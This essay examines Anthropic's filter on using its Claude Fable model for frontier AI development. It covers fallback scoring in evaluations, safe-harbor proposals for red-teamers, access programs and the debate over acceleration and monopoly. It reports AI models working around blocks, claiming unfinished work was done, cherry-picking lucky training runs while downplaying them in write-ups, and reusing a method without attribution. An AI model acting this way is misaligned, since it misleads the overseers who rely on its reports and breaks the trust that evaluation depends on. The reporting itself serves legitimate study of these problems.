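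The requests were also easier to recognize than much real work, because each had an obvious safety purpose and needed only one reply. In a long Claude Code session, the classifier may process a file that splits a model across eight graphics cards, with nothing to show that the researcher wants to study deception.

### Test scores that mix two models

The filters can also change the results of outside evaluators' tests. Many evaluators use Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute that gives a model tasks and scores its answers. The institute's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect handles blocks by Claude's classifiers.

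By default, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary answer. A refusal typically scores zero, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether the model failed the task or a classifier blocked the request. If the evaluator turns on fallback, an Opus model answers the blocked request, and the final score includes work by both models.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the classifiers block 20 of them. Fable solves 64 of the other 80, and Opus would solve 10 of the blocked ones.

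| Treatment of the 20 blocked tasks | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 64 of 100 | 64% |
| Let Opus answer them | 74 of 100 | 74% |
| Leave them out | 64 of 80 | 80% |

The best estimate of what a customer with fallback would get is 74%, while a customer without fallback would get 64%. The 80% score measures Fable's ability on the tasks the filters allow, but it may not reflect its ability on the blocked tasks if those are unusually hard.

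None of the three scores measures what the underlying model could do on all 100 tasks. To measure that, the evaluator would need a version without the relevant filters, which the verification programs provide only for security and biology. An evaluator who wants to know how well Claude can speed up frontier model development, one of the more important questions in AI safety, has to rely on Anthropic or on someone Anthropic has chosen.

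Filters can also make a model seem to improve when only the filter has changed. After Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August, the same model could have scored higher on a biology test because it answered more questions.

Inspect records which model produced each answer and counts the fallbacks in each task, including requests that the API sent straight to Opus after an earlier block. But when fallback succeeds, the API doesn't report the category of the original refusal, so an evaluator can see that Opus did part of the work without learning which filter caused the fallback.

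Agent tasks are harder to separate by model, because Fable may write the first half of a program and Opus the rest. If Fable is the grader and a classifier blocks it on some answers, Opus may score those by a slightly different standard.

Two evaluators can get different results from the same test. The fallback setting works on Anthropic's own API, but Inspect shows a warning and ignores it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and for batch jobs. In the example above, one evaluator would report 74% and the other 64%.

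Evaluators can set Inspect to treat a refusal as an error. By default, Inspect stops the whole test at the first error, so they also need to set it to continue after errors. Evaluators who publish a score for a Fable model should state which of these settings they used and how many tasks involved a fallback.

### Proposals for a research safe harbor

Independent researchers worried about losing their accounts long before Fable. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues argued that companies' terms of service discouraged good-faith safety research. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb has to send the same prompts as someone who wants to build one, and the company may suspend both accounts.

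"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed two protections for independent researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. Companies could provide this by letting independent bodies such as universities approve researchers in advance, or by offering a transparent appeal after a suspension.

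Longpre and colleagues argued that existing research programs were no substitute for independent access, and they did not want companies to make all these decisions themselves. A company that selects its own critics can favor friendly ones, and a researcher who will need access again may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company.

OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal. But it bans "unsolicited safety testing" without explanation, so a careful researcher would still ask permission before testing its models, and OpenAI could refuse.

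Anthropic has adopted parts of the idea. Its *Voluntary commitments* lists a policy for disclosing security vulnerabilities, with a public reporting form, and bug bounties that cover flaws in its classifiers. Someone who finds a way around a classifier can report it and may get paid. Many findings about AI safety don't fit that format. For example, a study showing that a model gives worse advice to poorer users doesn't describe a security vulnerability, and it may require thousands of prompts that look like misuse.

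The verification programs provide some of the protection Longpre and colleagues wanted, since an approved security researcher is less likely to be blocked. But the companies still decide who qualifies. OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem," which may favor established firms over a newcomer with an unusual idea. Anthropic can end access at its sole discretion. Approval for security work also doesn't protect a researcher who studies something else.

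### Who is left out

Students often depend on someone else's account. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic reserves one discounted plan for principal investigators, the scientists who lead research groups, at academic or nonprofit institutions. A doctoral student can join if their supervisor applies and adds them. Any researcher may apply for up to $50,000 in credits through a separate program, but receiving credits doesn't exempt them from filters.

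Small security firms can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but a self-employed tester may not meet the requirement for two certified people. One alternative is a recent credit, in the firm's name, for finding a vulnerability listed in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws. This option favors testers whose findings become public over those who sign confidentiality agreements with clients.

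Unlike most individuals, maintainers of open-source software can apply for Defense Access on their own. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for organizations that improve open-source security.

Researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services can't use these programs. Elsewhere, Anthropic considers an organization's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or that authorities could compel access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are reasonable concerns about a tool that can write exploits, but they could count against a hospital's security team because of national laws it can't change.

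### How far open-weight models fill the gap

People who don't qualify can use open-weight models instead, and for some research these are better. Interpretability researchers, for example, need to read and change a model's internal calculations. Claude's API doesn't allow this, but they can do both with an open-weight model on their own computer. The provider also can't change that model halfway through an experiment.

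Anthropic says that participants in its Fellows Program, which trains safety researchers, mainly use outside resources such as open-source models and public APIs, and that more than 80% of earlier participants produced papers. Useful safety research evidently doesn't always require special access to the newest Claude model. But the participants also had funding and advice from Anthropic's researchers, which most independent researchers lack.

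Hardware is another obstacle. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a single good graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, and running it requires a server with several expensive processors. Researchers can rent such a server or use a hosting company's API, but the hosting company has its own terms and can also suspend their accounts.

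Anthropic's rule on training with outputs applies to a researcher who trains a small open-weight model on Claude's answers to see which habits the model picks up, even if the researcher never releases it.

Someone who only needs help writing research code can use Opus 5 instead of an open-weight model. Researchers studying Fable itself, for example to learn whether it hides mistakes in machine-learning code, have to test Fable, and the filter may send some of those tests to Opus 5.

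## Reasons for restricting model development, and the objections

Researchers whose work sets off the filter on frontier model development lose the help of Anthropic's best public model. Anthropic defends this mainly by arguing that the world may become more dangerous if anyone can use such a model to build powerful AI faster.

### The argument from acceleration

The argument goes back to Section 6.1 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in February, four months before the filter. In the Fable 5 system card, the company applied it to customers. It has three steps:

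- Capable models speed up AI development.
- Other developers may use the extra speed to build models that are just as dangerous, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards."
- Giving those developers unrestricted help therefore raises the overall risk.

The conclusion follows only if faster AI development is more dangerous. Anthropic wrote that this "isn't obvious" and gave reasons on both sides in a footnote.

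| Faster development may raise the risk | Faster development may lower the risk |
|---|---|
| Researchers get less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous | Democracies keep their current lead over authoritarian states |
| Developers get less time to improve their safeguards by trial and error | Developers are more likely to build advanced AI with roughly today's methods, which mostly avoid the training most likely to produce dangerous goals |
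| Governments and the public get less time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it | Advanced AI arrives before computing hardware is extremely plentiful, which could make progress even faster and power imbalances worse |

The argument for preserving democracies' lead in AI supports a filter aimed at particular countries better than one that covers everybody. Anthropic already excludes Chinese companies, so among customers who obey the rules, the filter affects only those elsewhere. Slowing down Google or an American university does nothing to preserve that lead.

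The filter also closes a route to acceleration that Anthropic had not listed in Section 6.1, which is customers' use of Claude for AI research. In that section, the company worried that rivals would distill its models, study them, learn from leaks, and benefit from the investment and chip production that its success encourages. Extending the argument to customers made sense because Claude had become better at AI research by June. But Anthropic published no estimate of the added risk, and it wrote in the system card that it remained "uncertain about the severity of these risks."

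### Two descriptions of one filter

Anthropic explains the filter differently to developers. Its API documentation mentions competing AI models and the commercial terms, but not the pace of AI development or anyone's safeguards.

Anthropic's examples of blocked work, which include distributed training and chip design, fit a safety motive better than a commercial one, since a startup that sells a small chatbot needs little of either even though it competes with Anthropic. But the companies that need a lot of both are also Anthropic's most serious competitors, so the examples don't show which motive matters more.

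### How much Claude speeds up AI research

Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 was "well below the capability level of our human engineers" at AI research and development, based mainly on the company's own daily work with the model. Anthropic looked for mistakes in 886 uses of a nearly finished version and found 41 cases where Claude had stated an unverified guess as fact, 16 where it had reported work as done or checked when it wasn't, and 9 where it had worked around a block. In one case, Claude declared a software release healthy after checking for only one type of error, then undercounted the errors by a factor of 20 when it investigated the resulting incident.

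An unreliable assistant can still save a great deal of time. Anthropic's formal threshold for dangerous research ability is very high. A model must be able to replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, which Anthropic would judge by a sustained doubling of its own pace. In June, the company reported that AI was already providing a "meaningful acceleration" short of this threshold, mostly in engineering and less in research judgment.

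A large speedup in engineering can produce only a modest speedup in the whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent on engineering, and a model makes the engineering four times as fast. The project now takes 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 days, so it runs 1.6 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, the project would only be twice as fast.

The filter covers some of the work Claude does best. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model rewrites a kernel to make it run faster, and the company treats a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of human effort. Mythos 5's best result was a 431-fold speedup. A rival with a new chip and too few kernel engineers could get a lot of help from a model that is far from able to replace a research team.

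In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that AI could automate "a major component" of AI research, meaning the coding (Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*). In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production software, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

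One of Anthropic's statements is hard to reconcile with the system card. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the company said in early June that humans were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. If Claude makes most of the decisions about where the work goes next, it is doing more than engineering. Many of those decisions may be trivial, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic keeps most of its internal measurements private. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

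### Epoch AI's test of invention

Independent tests show more clearly what a model could do for someone outside the large laboratories. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method.

The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. The researchers gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Each had to come up with a method that beat a strong existing one, write the code, run the experiments and report the results.

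On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains made by breaking the task's rules. Even that gain seemed to come from older methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," meaning saved versions of the model being trained. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own.

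Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper also fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reimplementing SDPO without attribution. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments.

A careless developer with full access to these models could not have handed its research over to them. Neither could a university group, which would still need a person to supply the idea and check how many runs each reported gain was based on. Such a group mainly loses programming help when the filter blocks it.

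*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) supports this reading. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and those papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

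### TasteVal

Models do much better when the goal is clear and they can measure their progress. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. They wrote eight new tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model, and kept the details secret to keep the answers out of training data.

The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results. A separate agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. The 24 human experts worked through the same agent, and at least two attempted each task. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, within 120 hours of elapsed time.

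Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt by how much computing each needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours ÷ model's GPU hours

If the expert's best result took the full 40 hours and a model matched it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model ends with a lower score than the expert, the comparison uses the model's score instead.

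| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | Not given |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (seven tasks) | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results doubled only about every 14.6 months, so most of the recent gain is in speed. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

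The results probably overstate what models can do in frontier research, where quick, reliable scores are rare. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. They also labeled 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly new component. None of the experts' submissions had one either, so the tasks may not have called for invention.

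These numbers make access more valuable to a small laboratory than Epoch AI's test suggests. A graduate student with one H100 works under almost the same conditions as the test, and a multiplier of 2.3 means getting the same result in less than half the GPU time. A large laboratory would also benefit if the result carried over to thousands of processors running at once, which TasteVal did not test. The study is therefore the best outside support for Anthropic's first premise, but it also shows how much a mistaken block could slow a researcher with little computing power.

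Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn don't identify the task or explain the refusals, so it is unclear whether the filter on frontier model development caused them.

A developer with enough money can partly offset the effect of a block. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5, the model that answers blocked requests, think longer between experiments, it became about 1.38 times as efficient and was statistically indistinguishable from Opus 5.5, though the uncertainty was large. The total cost rose by 53%, which a national laboratory could easily afford but a student might not.

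These abilities are changing quickly. Both studies came out before Fable 5.2. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant skills were also getting harder to measure.

### Safety and monopoly

In June, Dean Ball raised the suspicion that safety serves as an excuse for monopoly. Replacing the hidden safeguards with a visible filter did not remove that suspicion, because Anthropic still gains when rivals can't use its best model.

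Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the secrecy but defended the restriction. He thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable to develop frontier models, even if those reasons are partly commercial. He considers it reasonable for a company to stop customers from using its product to build a competing one.

His defense is partly persuasive, since few people would expect a carmaker to lend its best engineers to a rival. But it treats the filter as an ordinary business decision, while Anthropic has presented it as a safety measure. Mowshowitz himself thought the company had damaged trust by emphasizing safety so strongly. If the public comes to see safety arguments as cover for business decisions, it may also discount them where the case is stronger, as with biological weapons.

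Anthropic's conduct fits a mixture of safety and commercial motives. It has no program to exempt developers who can show strong safeguards, though a company that cared only about safety would probably offer one to any such developer, including OpenAI. But Anthropic also focuses on large training runs and leaves the makers of small chatbots alone, which a company that cared only about sales would have little reason to do.

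### Open science

Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who objected in June to losing access for his own field, called the original policy "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety," Goldman reported. He argues in Interconnects that people who build and study models outside the few largest companies help society understand AI, and that this understanding is a safeguard. He doesn't believe that one private company will end up controlling such a powerful technology. He expects governments will want either to control it themselves or to have it open, and he considers openness much safer.

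Anthropic can answer that its filter should not affect the vast majority of AI research. This helps people who study the inner workings of existing models, but not Lambert, because training open models from scratch requires the pretraining pipelines and distributed training software that Anthropic named as restricted work.

A better answer is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its refusals, however careful the builder is, and the builder can't take the model back. Faster progress on open-weight models therefore gives dangerous abilities to more people sooner.

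How much a delay matters depends on what people do with it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October matched the top closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity. Software companies can use those months to find and fix flaws before everyone has a tool that exploits them. An extra month would help them, but outside researchers would also have to wait another month to examine a model of that strength on their own machines.

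The filter may also encourage the work it is supposed to slow. Lambert wrote that Anthropic's actions had given his colleagues a shared motivation to build models they could trust and change.

### Rivals with other models

If Fable blocks a request, the developer can send it to another company's model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 in October, while GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI has not announced a filter like Anthropic's. The largest rivals can also use their own models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later training of a smaller OpenAI model by itself.

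The filter can therefore slow a rival only to the extent that Fable is better than the best alternative for the job. An overall index can hide large differences on particular tasks, so Fable might still be much better at, say, writing kernels for an unusual chip. Anthropic could also argue that some company has to add a filter first, and that each provider that does so leaves rivals with fewer alternatives. For now, the filter probably does little to slow a determined laboratory with money.

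The objection that blocked developers can easily switch to GPT or Gemini weakens some of the others. If it is right, the filter does little to slow careless rivals, but it also does little harm to open science and gives Anthropic little extra power. The filter protects more, and harms outsiders more, if Fable is far ahead at the restricted work. Critics can't consistently say both that the filter is useless because equally good models are available and that it gives Anthropic control of the field.

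### The leading laboratory's own use

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, wrote in a post quoted by Goldman that Anthropic had chosen "the opposite of the safe path" by letting itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering anyone else who tried. He said the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

To illustrate his point with invented numbers, suppose the leading laboratory will build a dangerous kind of model in 12 months. Its closest rival will need 18 months with help from the leader's model, or 20 without it. The filter widens the gap between the two laboratories from six months to eight, but the first dangerous model still arrives in 12 months.

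Those two extra months are both the filter's benefit and the harm Howard describes. If the leader is careful and the rival careless, the leader can use the extra time to develop safeguards that others can copy. But if nobody should trust the leader with such an advantage, the filter has made things worse. Anthropic has acknowledged the danger in principle, warning in February that automated research under human control could disrupt the balance of power within and between nations. Behnam Neyshabur, the former Anthropic researcher, objected to concentration even without misuse because he believes it slows science.

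Howard's point shows that the filter can't delay the first dangerous model if the company that runs the filter is going to build it. It doesn't follow that removing the filter would be safer, because removing it would speed up the rival and leave the leader's pace unchanged.

Anthropic's best reply is that it is more careful than the developers who would overtake it if it slowed down. Its record of being careful is mixed. The company publishes long risk reports and invites outside reviews, some of them unfavorable. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating of that risk.

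In August Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse is a reason to ask for evidence when a company assumes that its own safeguards are stronger than those of others. It doesn't show that other laboratories do better, since they may have had similar lapses without disclosing them.

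### Limits that laboratories set for themselves

Anthropic used to have a broader limit on its own work, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported the company's argument that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic gives much the same reason for restricting customers, and in both cases its distrust of other developers leads to a policy that lets it continue development.

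In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced new limits in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2." As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make AI more powerful). It also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI had earlier taken a similar step by delaying GPT-6 Astra.

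The 14-day wait is the closest match to the filter because both restrict the use of a finished model to build the next one, but they are still far from equal.

| | Customers | Anthropic's researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted work | Frontier model development | Capabilities research |
| How long the limit lasts | No end date | 14 days for each new frontier model |
| Enforcement | A classifier checks each request | The company keeps its own promise |

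TasteVal gives a rough idea of how much a two-week wait matters. If the best models' efficiency doubles every three months, it rises by about 11% in two weeks. Customers are further behind, because their fallback model is Opus 5, whose system card predates Fable 5.2 by 108 days. At the same rate, efficiency would more than double over that time.

The six-week delay is a more serious concession because it postpones a model that Anthropic wants to sell. But smaller experiments continue during the delay, and Anthropic's researchers can keep using its existing models for them.

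To answer Howard fully, Anthropic would have to limit its own researchers to the model it gives blocked customers, or let an outside body decide who may use the strongest models for this work. Anthropic would lose its lead under the first option if competitors didn't do the same, and it has already rejected that kind of one-sided restraint. The second option would require rules that bind everyone.

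Amodei proposed something like that in the same essay, a law requiring frontier laboratories to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic and OpenAI would face the same wait, and neither could shorten it alone. The law alone would not help an outside researcher like Lambert, because Anthropic's filter would still block his requests after the wait.
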